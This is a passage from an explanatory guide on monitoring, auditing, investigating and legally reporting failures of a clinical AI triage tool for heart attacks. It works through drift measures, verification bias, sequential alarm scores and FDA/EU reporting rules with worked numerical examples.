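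She also needed to know the tool's record on such patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether its developers studied patients like one's own and what happens when the model is wrong. A nurse can't research this during a shift, so the hospital has to give her the answers for this tool. General lessons about AI evidently weren't enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan. Practising on real cases that this tool got wrong would probably help nurses more, though nobody seems to have tested that.

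Finally, the nurse had to be free to act on her doubts. The safety case already lets nurses move anyone up the queue without giving a reason, and it should also let them order a troponin test themselves. In the 2026 interview study *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but appears certain. A consultant surgeon among them thought a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer.

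Managers can easily make this worse by treating false alarms as mistakes. A nurse who catches 70% of the tool's misses would move about 120 of the 865 unflagged patients without chest pain up the queue, and about 80 of those 120, or two in three, would turn out not to be having a heart attack. If the department counts those 80 against her, even though she is doing her job well, she will soon learn to leave such patients where they are.

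## Monitoring the tool after deployment

The hospital tested the tool and its nurses before launch, but both can change afterwards. A supplier may replace the ECG machines, or the nurses may gradually stop looking twice at patients without a flag. In either case, the software keeps producing scores. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, call such cases "silent failures" because clinicians get no warning that the model has stopped working as intended.

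### What the hospital can watch, and how soon

Some evidence about the tool is available at once, but the evidence that matters most arrives last:

| When | What the hospital learns | Example | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Inputs, outputs and faults | The share of patients flagged; ECGs that failed to upload | Whether the flags are right |
| Within days | Disagreement between staff and tool | A nurse moves an unflagged patient up the queue | Who was right |
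| After weeks | Final diagnoses, readmissions and deaths | A patient returns with a heart attack | Attacks that nobody diagnosed |

A tool's outputs alone can quickly reveal a large fault, but they can miss one that affects few patients. In a department with 40 patients a day, the triage tool flags about 50 a week, and chance would usually move that count between 38 and 63. If a new ECG machine lowered every score, as in the earlier example where sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the tool would flag only about 25 patients a week, and anyone checking the count would notice within a week or two. Now suppose a version of the tool that caught 90% of atypical heart attacks dropped back to 45%. The department sees about three such attacks a week, so the count would fall by only one or two, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

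The rate at which nurses disagree with the tool is harder to interpret. For every 865 unflagged patients without chest pain, a nurse who does her job well moves about 120 up the queue. If that number falls to 20, the tool may have improved, or the nurses may have started to defer to it.

All this depends on the hospital keeping records. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format called MedLog, modelled on the event logs that computer systems keep. Each use of a model creates a record with nine fields: a header (including the time), the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal artefacts such as confidence scores, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. Software can add the outcome weeks later, and a record exists even if the model crashed. In the woman's case, the record would preserve what the nurse typed and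 which version of the tool scored it.

The team tried MedLog in four places, including a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, where it logged a model that warns when tetanus is getting worse. In one patient, staff had dismissed or doubted five alerts that came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Another 20 alerts were false alarms. Counting dismissed alerts as model errors would have given 25 errors instead of 20.

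### When a change in the data matters

Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time at the site using the tool. It comes in three forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk as before. This happens, for instance, when more patients arrive without chest pain. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. In concept drift, the same symptoms and ECG indicate a different risk than before, for instance because a new drug has changed who has heart attacks.

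Software can measure how far the inputs have moved. The program described by Fernández-Narro and colleagues mainly uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For the old distribution P, the new distribution Q and their average M, it is

distance = √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

where D(P‖M) is the average, over patients from P, of the logarithm (to base 2) of how much likelier each value is under P than under M. The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap.

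The distance measures how much an input has changed, but not how the change affects patients. If the share of patients without chest pain rises from 10% to 30%, the distance for that input is 0.22. In the earlier example, this change doubled the number of missed heart attacks. If the hospital renames all its ECG machines in the database, the distance for the machine's name is 1, but patients are unaffected as long as the tool doesn't use the name.

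Statistical significance doesn't help much either. With 7,300 patients in each half of the year and a typical spread in age, a difference of about seven months in average age would be significant but would hardly affect the diagnosis of heart attacks. A drift alarm is best treated as a reason to look at the tool's results.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a tool works well because its performance hasn't drifted. Suppose the hospital had deployed the original tool, and it caught 45% of atypical attacks both on the first day and a year later. A drift detector would raise no alarm because the inputs, outputs and error rate were all stable, even though the tool was still missing 55% of these attacks.

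*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that separate these problems. The first checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount since before deployment, and the second checks whether it is below a fixed minimum. The original tool would pass the first test every month because its performance stays at 45%, but it would fail the second because the hospital requires 83.5%. A hospital that can run only one test should choose the fixed minimum.

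### The heart attacks that nobody finds

To apply a minimum, the hospital has to know how many attacks the tool missed. Doctors test nearly everyone whom the tool flags but fewer of the other patients, so they find a smaller share of the attacks it missed than of those it caught. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. If staff test every flagged patient and a random share v of the others, the sensitivity they will calculate is

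apparent sensitivity = Se / [Se + v(1 − Se)]

where Se is the true sensitivity. For atypical attacks, Se is 45%. If doctors test half the unflagged patients, they will calculate 62%. If they test one in ten, they will calculate 89%, and the tool will appear to meet the requirement of 83.5%. The fewer patients staff test, the better the tool looks.

The safety case's rule against discharging patients without a troponin result would close this gap, but staff are most likely to skip tests when the department is full. A hospital without such a rule, or with one that staff often break, needs another way to find missed heart attacks.

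The most reliable way to find missed heart attacks is a random audit. Staff pick unflagged patients at random and, before the patients leave the department, give them the troponin tests they would otherwise not have had. A useful target is to audit enough patients to expect three misses, because the chance of finding none is then only about 5%. Of all unflagged patients, 1.2% are having a heart attack, so the hospital has to audit about 250. Among those without chest pain the share is 6.4%, so about 47 are enough. The department with 40 patients a day sees that many in two weeks.

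An audit of 47 patients can show that misses exist, but it measures their rate poorly. If it finds three misses, the 95% confidence interval for the residual risk runs from about 1% to 18%. Three or more misses would turn up about 7% of the time even if the true risk were 2%. If the audit finds none, the risk could still be as high as 6%. The hospital would need to audit about 150 patients without finding a miss to conclude that the risk is below 2%.

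Because the sample is random, staff can use it to estimate how many heart attacks the tool missed. In 100 days, 400 patients without chest pain arrive and 40 of them are having a heart attack. The original tool flags 18 of the 40. If staff audit half of the unflagged patients and find 11 attacks, they can estimate that the tool missed 22 in all, which gives a sensitivity of 18 in 40, or 45%. They can't do this if doctors choose whom to test, because doctors will choose the patients who look ill.

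Dolin and colleagues suggest saving effort by labelling the patients for whom a group of models gives the least certain predictions. But models trained on the same records would probably have made similar predictions for the woman, so this kind of audit would have missed her.

Linking hospital records to later readmissions and deaths is cheaper and covers every patient, but it takes at least a month and finds only some of the missed heart attacks. In the audit of the training data, it found 15 of every 40. If the rate is the same after deployment, it will find about four of the 11 untested heart attacks per 1,000 patients without chest pain in the earlier hazard analysis. Linkage is most useful as a check on the audit. For example, the case of a patient who was discharged after a negative audit result and died of a heart attack a week later deserves close review.

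### A separate alarm for patients without chest pain

Suppose the hospital learns of every heart attack and has set an alarm to go off when there is evidence that the tool's overall sensitivity is below 90%. In 25 days the department sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are having a heart attack. The original tool flags about 90 of the 100. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, so the hospital will get only an occasional false alarm, however long it monitors the tool.

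In the same 25 days, ten people arrive with a heart attack but no chest pain, and the tool misses five or six of them. If its sensitivity for these patients were 90%, the chance of five or more misses would be 0.16%. Even at the required 83.5%, the chance would be only 1.5%. Less than a month of data on these ten patients is therefore enough to raise serious doubt about the tool, which pooled data on all patients would not do however long they were collected.

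The same thing happened in a far larger deployment. Noori and colleagues used MedLog at Mount Sinai in New York to follow a model from Epic that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. The log covered 2.9 million predictions. The model predicted too many missed appointments at most times of day, but in the evening it predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their appointments, and 58.5% did. Evening appointments accounted for only 0.07% of the predictions, so they had almost no effect on the overall figures. Many of them were women's health appointments, which were rare at other times. A missed appointment is much less serious than a missed heart attack, but errors in a small group of patients can be just as hard to see in a diagnostic tool's overall figures.

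### Checking after every patient without raising constant false alarms

A hospital that tests its results often enough will eventually get a false alarm. If it runs a statistical test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. If it tests five groups of patients separately each month, the chance is about 95%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one.

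Performance measures vary more by chance when a group has few patients, which can set off false alarms. In Bern, Noori and colleagues followed a model called BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. They tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women in 18-day periods. In one period the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.31, and the running total they used as an alarm briefly crossed its warning limit. The pilot included only 64 women in 114 days, or about ten per period. The team thinks these small numbers probably caused the spike.

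Dolin and colleagues recommend "anytime-valid" methods for hospitals that run many such checks. With these, the false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how often anyone looks. One simple version keeps a running score for the audited patients without chest pain. It tests the claim that their residual risk is at most 2% against the possibility that it is 6%:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. For every audited patient who was having a heart attack, staff multiply the score by 0.06/0.02, which is 3.
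3. For every audited patient who wasn't, they multiply it by 0.94/0.98, which is about 0.96.
4. If the score ever reaches 20, they raise the alarm.

The score works like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the tool. If the true risk is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.96, which rounds to 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that in such a game, the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore update the score after every patient for years and keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the true risk is below 2%, the chance is lower still.

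The score is 5.8 after 40 audited patients with three misses, and about 25 after 60 patients with five misses, by which point the alarm has gone off. At the original tool's risk of 6.4%, the alarm takes about 110 audited patients on average to go off, or roughly a month.

If the tool works well for a year, the score sinks so close to zero that it might need another year to recover after the tool gets worse. A variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. It reacts much faster if the tool gets worse after a long good period, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. With a limit of 1,000 instead of 20, false alarms will be at least 1,000 audited patients apart on average, which is more than nine months in this department. A rise in the risk to 6.4% would set off the alarm after about ten weeks. The hospital can run both scores on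 the same patients.

### How staff change the results they are measured by

Clinicians' responses to the tool alter the data that the hospital uses to judge it. In Bern, staff measured lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within four hours of 74% of the alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarms may not have caused the extra tests, since a doctor could have noticed the same deterioration independently. Whatever the reason, if staff test patients more often after an alarm, they will find more disease in those patients than in equally ill patients who had no alarm.

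The model's predictions also depended on what staff did. Among patients whose circulation was going to fail within eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to use a recent test as a sign that somebody was worried. If nobody worried about a patient, she got no new test, so her score fell, and the low score gave staff no reason to order one. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment but found only a minor one, because they had excluded periods with missing measurements.

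Judging a tool by deaths can understate its accuracy, because treatment saves some of the patients it flags. Suppose a hospital measures the share of fatal heart attacks that its triage tool flagged, because deaths are easy to count. The tool flags 900 of 1,000 heart attacks. Prompt treatment cuts the death rate from 10% to 5%, so 45 of the flagged patients die, along with 10 of the 100 it missed. The tool appears to have caught 45 of 55 fatal attacks, or 82%. If treatment improves and only 2% of the flagged patients die, the figure drops to 18 of 28, or 64%, although the tool still flags 90% of all heart attacks.

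The hospital can avoid most of this by judging the tool on troponin results from the day of arrival, which later treatment can't change, and by choosing patients to audit regardless of the tool's flag or anyone's suspicions. Deaths and delays are still worth counting because they show whether the whole system helps patients, but they don't show whether the tool or the staff need attention.

These distortions are also a reason not to replace monitoring with a tool that keeps learning from new patients. Dolin and colleagues object that such tools need frequent correct diagnoses and that a constantly changing model is hard to audit. If the triage tool learned this way, each patient whom it didn't flag and nobody tested would count as a healthy example, so it would become more confident that people like the woman are healthy.

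### What hospitals and manufacturers do now

Few manufacturers have published plans for monitoring their tools after deployment. In a 2024 review cited by Dolin and colleagues, Vijaytha Muralidharan and others found such plans for only 9% of the FDA-registered AI tools they examined. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some of the other manufacturers may have unpublished plans.

Hospitals have mostly improvised their monitoring of AI tools. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one senior informatics officer said that about five years earlier "we weren’t monitoring anything", and that the institution then settled on yearly checks. There is also little research on which methods work. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls the evidence on specific methods "sparse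 and heterogeneous".

Radiology is furthest ahead in monitoring AI tools after deployment. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares the outputs of imaging tools with radiologists' reports. A language model reads each report and extracts the finding, such as whether there was a bleed in the brain. The registry covers 12 uses, and a hospital can compare its results with those of other sites that use AI for the same purpose. The hospital can then review the cases where the tool and the report disagree.

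This design avoids much of the blind spot in triage, because a radiologist reads every scan whether or not the tool flagged it. But the radiologists' reports can differ from the true diagnosis. A radiologist who has seen the tool's output may repeat its mistake, as the NHS screening readers did when the AI failed to mark a cancer, and the registry would then count the shared miss as agreement. Hospitals could reduce this problem by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans without the AI. None of the 12 uses involves heart attacks, so the registry can't be used to monitor the triage tool.

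Several American hospitals have described their own monitoring programmes. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's, which checks whether the system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Vanderbilt University (2025) designed a dashboard to monitor tools across its health system after interviewing the people who would use it. No hospital seems to have published both the results and the costs of such a programme.

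The closest cost estimate comes from *FLARE* (2026), a framework for hospitals deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. It puts a local evaluation on 344 cases at about 25 Canadian dollars per case, 84% of which pays radiologists to label the cases and review the results. At that rate, an audit of 250 patients would cost around 6,400 dollars, although the triage tool's audit would need blood tests and a cardiologist instead of a radiologist. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) names the availability of experts as the main limit on how much a hospital can evaluate. This limit is another reason to concentrate audits on patients without chest pain, where finding each miss takes about a fifth as many tests.

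### A monitoring plan for the triage tool

Keyes and colleagues want each plan to specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what that person must do. The last two are easy to leave out. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies from many industries and found that the proposed systems rarely linked their warning signals to human accountability. IHI, an American healthcare improvement organisation, describes hospitals where a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. This arrangement works only if one specific person is responsible for responding to each alarm.

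Assume that the hospital has installed a retrained version of the tool, which caught 126 of 140 atypical attacks in validation. Its plan might look like this:

| Measure | Groups | Review | Alarm limit | Owner and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scored without a usable ECG | Each ECG machine | Daily | More than 4 in a day | IT lead switches the tool off until the data feed works |
| Patients flagged | With and without chest pain | Weekly | Outside the range of 95% of weeks in the silent trial | Data scientist looks for the cause |
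| Unflagged patients sent home without a troponin result | With and without chest pain | Daily | Any patient | Nurse in charge calls the patient back |
| Heart attacks among unflagged patients | All without chest pain; a random tenth of those with it | After every result | Score of 40 since launch, or 1,000 on CUSUM | Senior emergency doctor stops use of the tool in that group |
| Unflagged patients whom nurses move up the queue | Without chest pain | Monthly | Less than half the rate in the first month | Senior triage nurse retrains staff on attacks the tool missed |
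| Heart attacks and deaths within 30 days of discharge | With and without chest pain | Monthly | Any case | Clinical safety officer reviews the record |

The hospital runs the test in two groups, so the limit for the score since launch is 40 instead of 20. Each group then has a 1/40 chance of a false alarm, which keeps the combined chance from this test at 5%. Sex, age and type of ECG machine belong in the monthly review, but automatic alarms for all of them would be wrong too often.

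The hospital needs the manufacturer's help to run the plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that they explicitly divide the monitoring work when the hospital buys the tool. For this tool, the contract should give the hospital access to every score, including those that staff don't see, and require notice before any update. After an update, both scores should start again at 1, because the earlier results came from a different version of the software.

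Before launch, the hospital has to decide what will make it switch the tool off, for the same reason that it set the 2% limit before seeing any results. In its new practice guidelines for imaging AI, the American College of Radiology likewise asks sites to define "stop rules". A single missed heart attack is a poor trigger, because even the retrained tool would miss one every four or five days in this department and would be shut down in its first week. But the hospital should switch the tool off at once after a single miss with a technical cause. If the woman's ECG never reached the tool, for example, the next patient's may not either.

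When the score reaches its limit for patients without chest pain, the tool should stop running for those patients the same day, and all of them should get an early troponin test. The tool can keep running for patients with chest pain, because it still catches 95% of their heart attacks and switching it off would leave them with the nurses' judgement alone. If the score reaches its limit for both groups, or nobody can tell which patients a fault affects, the tool should stop running for everyone. Nurses need to practise working without it in advance.

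Any doctor on duty should be able to switch the tool off without asking the manufacturer or a manager. Switching it back on should require agreement from both the senior emergency doctor and the clinical safety officer, neither of whom should be responsible for the department's waiting times.

The plan also needs a rule for missing results. If the cardiologist who confirms the diagnoses goes on leave, no new misses enter the record, so the score stops changing and the dashboard shows no new problems. The tool should therefore switch off automatically for any group whose audit is more than two weeks behind.

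## Investigating a misread case, correcting the tool and meeting legal duties

Suppose a doctor tests the woman's troponin four hours after she arrived and finds that she is having a heart attack. She survives, but with lasting damage to her heart. The hospital bought the original tool because of its 90% sensitivity and has no separate figure for patients without chest pain. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) argues that health systems need plans for tracking such events and clear rules about who is accountable. The hospital's plan might look like this:

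| Step | When | What staff do | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for the patient | At once | Treat her and tell her what happened | Waiting for the investigation before telling her |
| Preserve the evidence | Same day | Save the input, the output and the model version | Letting an update overwrite the version |
| Restrict the tool if necessary | Same day | Test troponin early in everyone without chest pain | Demanding proof first |
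| Look for similar cases | First week | Find every recent heart attack without chest pain | Counting only the misses |
| Find the cause | Weeks | Rerun the saved case with one change at a time | Stopping at "nurse error" |
| Correct the tool | Weeks to months | Choose a new threshold, narrower use, retraining or withdrawal | Helping one group at another's expense |
| Revalidate | Before release | Test the new version on new patients | Testing on the cases that prompted the correction |
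| Report | From the first day | Tell the maker and, where the law requires it, the regulator | Waiting until the cause is known |

Reporting comes last in the table because it continues until the end, but the legal deadlines start when the hospital or the maker learns of the injury.

### The first day

A doctor should tell the woman that staff missed her heart attack at triage, that they used software there, and that nobody yet knows why it didn't flag her. The doctor should also tell her when the hospital will give her more information.

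Staff then save the original ECG file, the exact words the nurse typed, the score, the threshold, the model version and a picture of the screen. If the tool runs on the maker's servers, the hospital has to ask the maker to keep a working copy of that version. Without one, nobody can later find out whether the tool would have assigned the same score to another patient's data.

The incident form needs a field for AI involvement. Otherwise, staff may file the case as a triage delay, and nobody will connect it with the tool. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes health systems that are adding such flags and collecting the reports in one place.

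One miss doesn't justify switching the tool off unless a technical fault caused it, but it can justify a small precaution. The department sees four patients a day without chest pain, and giving an early troponin test to those the tool doesn't flag would take about 97 tests over a four-week investigation. The tests would find about six missed heart attacks if the tool misses 55% of those in this group, and about one if it misses 10%. Finding even one may justify 97 blood tests, so the hospital needn't wait for proof that the tool often misses these patients' heart attacks. A hospital that had recently validated the tool on this group would have less reason to act on a single case.

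### Chance or pattern

The department sees about three heart attacks without chest pain a week. Suppose staff search the records for the week before the woman's visit and find three such patients, none of whom the tool flagged. The probability of three misses in three cases is

0.10³ = 0.001 if the tool misses 10% of these attacks

0.55³ = 0.166 if it misses 55%

So the evidence favours the higher rate by 166 to 1. The probability that the tool has a systematic fault also depends on what staff had reason to believe beforehand. If these are the only two possible rates, the probability of the higher one is now 95% if staff had put it at 1 in 10, or 63% if they had put it at 1 in 100.

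Three cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is 29% to 100%). But to stay within the hospital's 2% limit on residual risk, the tool can miss at most 16.5% of these attacks, so three cases are enough to doubt that it meets the requirement.

The woman isn't one of the three, because her missed case prompted the search. If staff had counted her and found only two others, the evidence would be 30 to 1.

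The search also has to include the heart attacks that the tool flagged, because a search of only complaints and incident reports would find only misses, however good the tool was. The evidence against the tool can still be strong when the search finds some hits. If a longer search found ten atypical attacks and the tool had missed five, the evidence would favour a miss rate of 55% over one of 10% by 157 to 1, almost the same as before.

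The calculation is valid only if staff chose the group before they saw whom the tool had missed. Patients without chest pain are a valid choice, because doctors already knew their heart attacks are easy to overlook. Suppose instead that someone reads the files of missed patients and notices that the tool missed all three women over 70 who came by ambulance at night. Age, sex, symptoms, time of day and means of arrival can be combined into hundreds of such groups. With 200 separate groups of three heart attacks each, a tool that misses 10% at random has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of missing all three in at least one group. With 1,000 groups, the chance is 63%.

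A pattern noticed this way may still be real. Staff should write it down as a suspicion and test it on patients from another period, leaving out those in whom it was first noticed.

### Finding the cause

With the saved data, investigators can rerun the woman's case and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if the tool now flags her |
|---|---|
| The version that the hospital originally tested | A later update |
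| Her symptoms as she described them, instead of the nurse's two words | Incomplete entry at the desk |
| The other ECG machine's pattern in the same tracing | A shortcut |
| A second ECG from a few minutes later | Noise, a loose electrode or a change in her heart |

They should repeat each change on the other three patients, because a cause found by rerunning one case may apply only to her. If no change makes the tool flag any of the four, they should next check how many such patients are in the training data and how they were labelled.

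A person may have caused the error. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose HeartFlow analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been wrong and urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow's own investigation found that one of its analysts had made the mistake, not the software.

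That may well be right, but a company has an interest in clearing its software, so the hospital should ask to see the evidence. The hospital should be equally wary of its own conclusions about staff. If the nurse typed only "nausea" because the form had room for two words and eleven people were waiting, retraining her won't prevent another miss.

Patients can also contribute to a misreading without knowing it. Cambridge Judge Business School describes an experiment in which people described their symptoms less well when they thought they were talking to an AI instead of a doctor. A hospital that lets patients enter their own symptoms on a screen should check whether those whose diagnosis was missed left out something they later told a nurse.

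### Four corrections and the errors they can cause

The table shows what each correction might do per 10,000 patients. It assumes that staff rely on the tool's flag, and that without the tool, nurses would catch 85% of all heart attacks and 60% of the atypical ones, as in an earlier example. The figures for the new threshold assume the same bell curves as before, and those for the retrained model are invented.

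| Correction | Atypical attacks caught, of 100 | Typical attacks caught, of 900 | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 855 | |
| Lower threshold for patients without chest pain | 93 | 855 | About 480 more false alarms |
| No output for patients without chest pain; troponin tests for all of them | 100 | 855 | 865 more early blood tests |
| Retraining | 85 | 828 | 27 more typical attacks missed |
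| Withdrawal | 60 | 790 | 65 more typical attacks missed |

Changing the threshold is the fastest change to the tool itself, but here it would overwhelm the doctors with false alarms, and patients with real heart attacks would wait longer. Narrowing the tool's use works best in theory, but it depends on the laboratory keeping up and on nurses not entering "chest discomfort" just to get a result. It also depends on nurses asking about chest pain correctly, because a patient who calls her pain "pressure" could be put in the wrong group.

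Retraining changes the scores of every patient, including those for whom the tool worked well. In the table, the retrained tool catches 40 more atypical attacks but misses 27 typical ones that the old version caught. Most doctors would probably accept this net gain of 13, even though those 27 patients would have been better off with the old version.

Withdrawing the tool would do more harm here than leaving its use unchanged, because nurses alone would catch 15 more atypical attacks but 65 fewer typical ones. The hospital should narrow the tool's use at once and keep it narrow until a retrained version has passed its tests.

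### Revalidating the new version

The final test can't include the woman or the other three patients, because the developer will have used their cases to find the fault and may have added them to the training data. It needs new patients, in the numbers calculated earlier.

The developer should also run both versions on the same past patients and count the changes in each direction. For the 900 typical attacks in the example, the totals would look like this:

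| | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged | 810 | 45 |
| Old version missed | 18 | 27 |

The new version catches 45 − 18 = 27 fewer attacks than the old one. The standard error of this difference is about the square root of 45 + 18, or 8. The loss is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The two sensitivities alone, 95% and 92%, don't show that the new version misses 45 patients whom the old one caught. Doctors should read those 45 files before the release. If most of the patients have diabetes, for example, the retraining may have created a new systematic error while correcting the old one.

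After a short silent trial to check the data feed, the hospital can turn the new version on. Staff need to know what has changed, because nurses who learned to distrust the old version with certain patients may otherwise distrust the new one with the wrong patients. The NHS clinical safety standards also require an update to the safety case.

### Adverse-event reports on AI devices

The main public record of such failures in the United States is MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023. Almost two thirds concerned either a system that identifies microbes or a home blood glucose meter. Reporters classified 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths, neither of which seems to have been related to the device.

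The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It therefore can't show that diagnostic AI rarely harms people, or that these two products are bad. Their manufacturers may report more diligently than others. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32% give no date, so a hospital can't use them to find out whether a tool fails in places like its own.

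Babic and colleagues suggest several reasons why misdiagnoses don't reach the database. A doctor who finds a tool useless may ignore it without telling anyone. More fundamentally, the database collects individual events, but a wrong probability can be seen only across a group of patients. If a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease and only 30 have it, the tool is badly calibrated, but no single case proves this.

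The same is true of the woman's case. The fault is the 55% miss rate among patients like her, and the standard categories for a single report don't cover it. The hospital should still describe the pattern in its report, including the number of similar patients and how many of them the tool missed.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls are another source of evidence on failures. A recall doesn't always take a product off the market, since a manufacturer can often correct software that is already in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall records up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. Of the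 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

A newer study makes the link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43:

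| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is threefold, but after adjustment for other features, the recall rate was only 39% higher when information was missing, with an interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. For a typical device without reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. Whether a device included hardware made a much larger difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices.

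So devices without published studies probably have more recalls, but it is unclear how much of this is due to a lack of testing. Both studies relied on public information, and a company may have tested its device without publishing the results. A recall can also mean that a company looks for faults and corrects them. In the study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The team suggests that investors may push such companies to launch too early, but companies with more customers would also hear about more faults.

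Even a published study doesn't protect small groups of patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 43 recalled devices, found clinical studies for 13 of them. One of the 13 gave information by sex and two by age.

For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE or among the safety notices on the websites of 18 European regulators. They matched records by product and company name, so they will have missed some. Still, a hospital shouldn't take a lack of reports about its tool as evidence that the tool is safe. Where these sources did record problems with recalled devices, the most common kind concerned how people used the device (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong output (10).

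### Reporting and correcting a device under US law

The triage tool is a medical device in the United States because it analyses an ECG to help diagnose a disease. Under the reporting rules that Babic and colleagues summarise, a manufacturer must tell the FDA if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Poor design, poor labelling and user error all count as possible causes, so the manufacturer must report such an event even if a nurse used the tool wrongly.

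Hospitals must also report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The woman's permanent heart damage would count as a serious injury if the hospital has reason to think the tool contributed to it.

A correction may also need the FDA's permission. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally has to submit a new application, which may leave the faulty version in use for months. A predetermined change control plan can avoid this delay. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application.

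For the triage tool, the plan could allow retraining on more patients without chest pain, provided that the new version reaches 83.5% sensitivity for them and loses no more than one percentage point of sensitivity for patients with chest pain. The retrained version in the earlier example loses three points, so the manufacturer could not release it under this plan.

Under the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, software for clinicians can fall outside the legal definition of a device if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and it lets clinicians check the basis for its recommendations themselves. A tool that reads ECGs fails the first condition. A program that works only from the nurse's typed history might meet both, and then the duty to report its misses as device events wouldn't apply. A hospital that uses such a program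 should require the supplier to accept similar duties in the contract.

The rules for generative AI are unsettled. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a non-binding discussion paper seeking views on how to assess the risks of devices that use it, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

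### The rules in the EU and the UK

EU law has stricter deadlines than US law for most injuries:

| | Serious incident | Death or unexpected serious deterioration | Serious threat to public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days |
| Great Britain | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days |

These are the longest times a manufacturer may take after it learns of the incident. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must also send users a field safety notice when it corrects a device for safety reasons. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, even if none of them would need a report on its own, which comes closer to solving the problem with individual reports.

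The regulation puts software in a higher risk class if its errors could lead to death or a serious decline in a patient's health. An outside certification body would therefore have to assess the triage tool before it is sold and approve significant changes to it, including most retraining.

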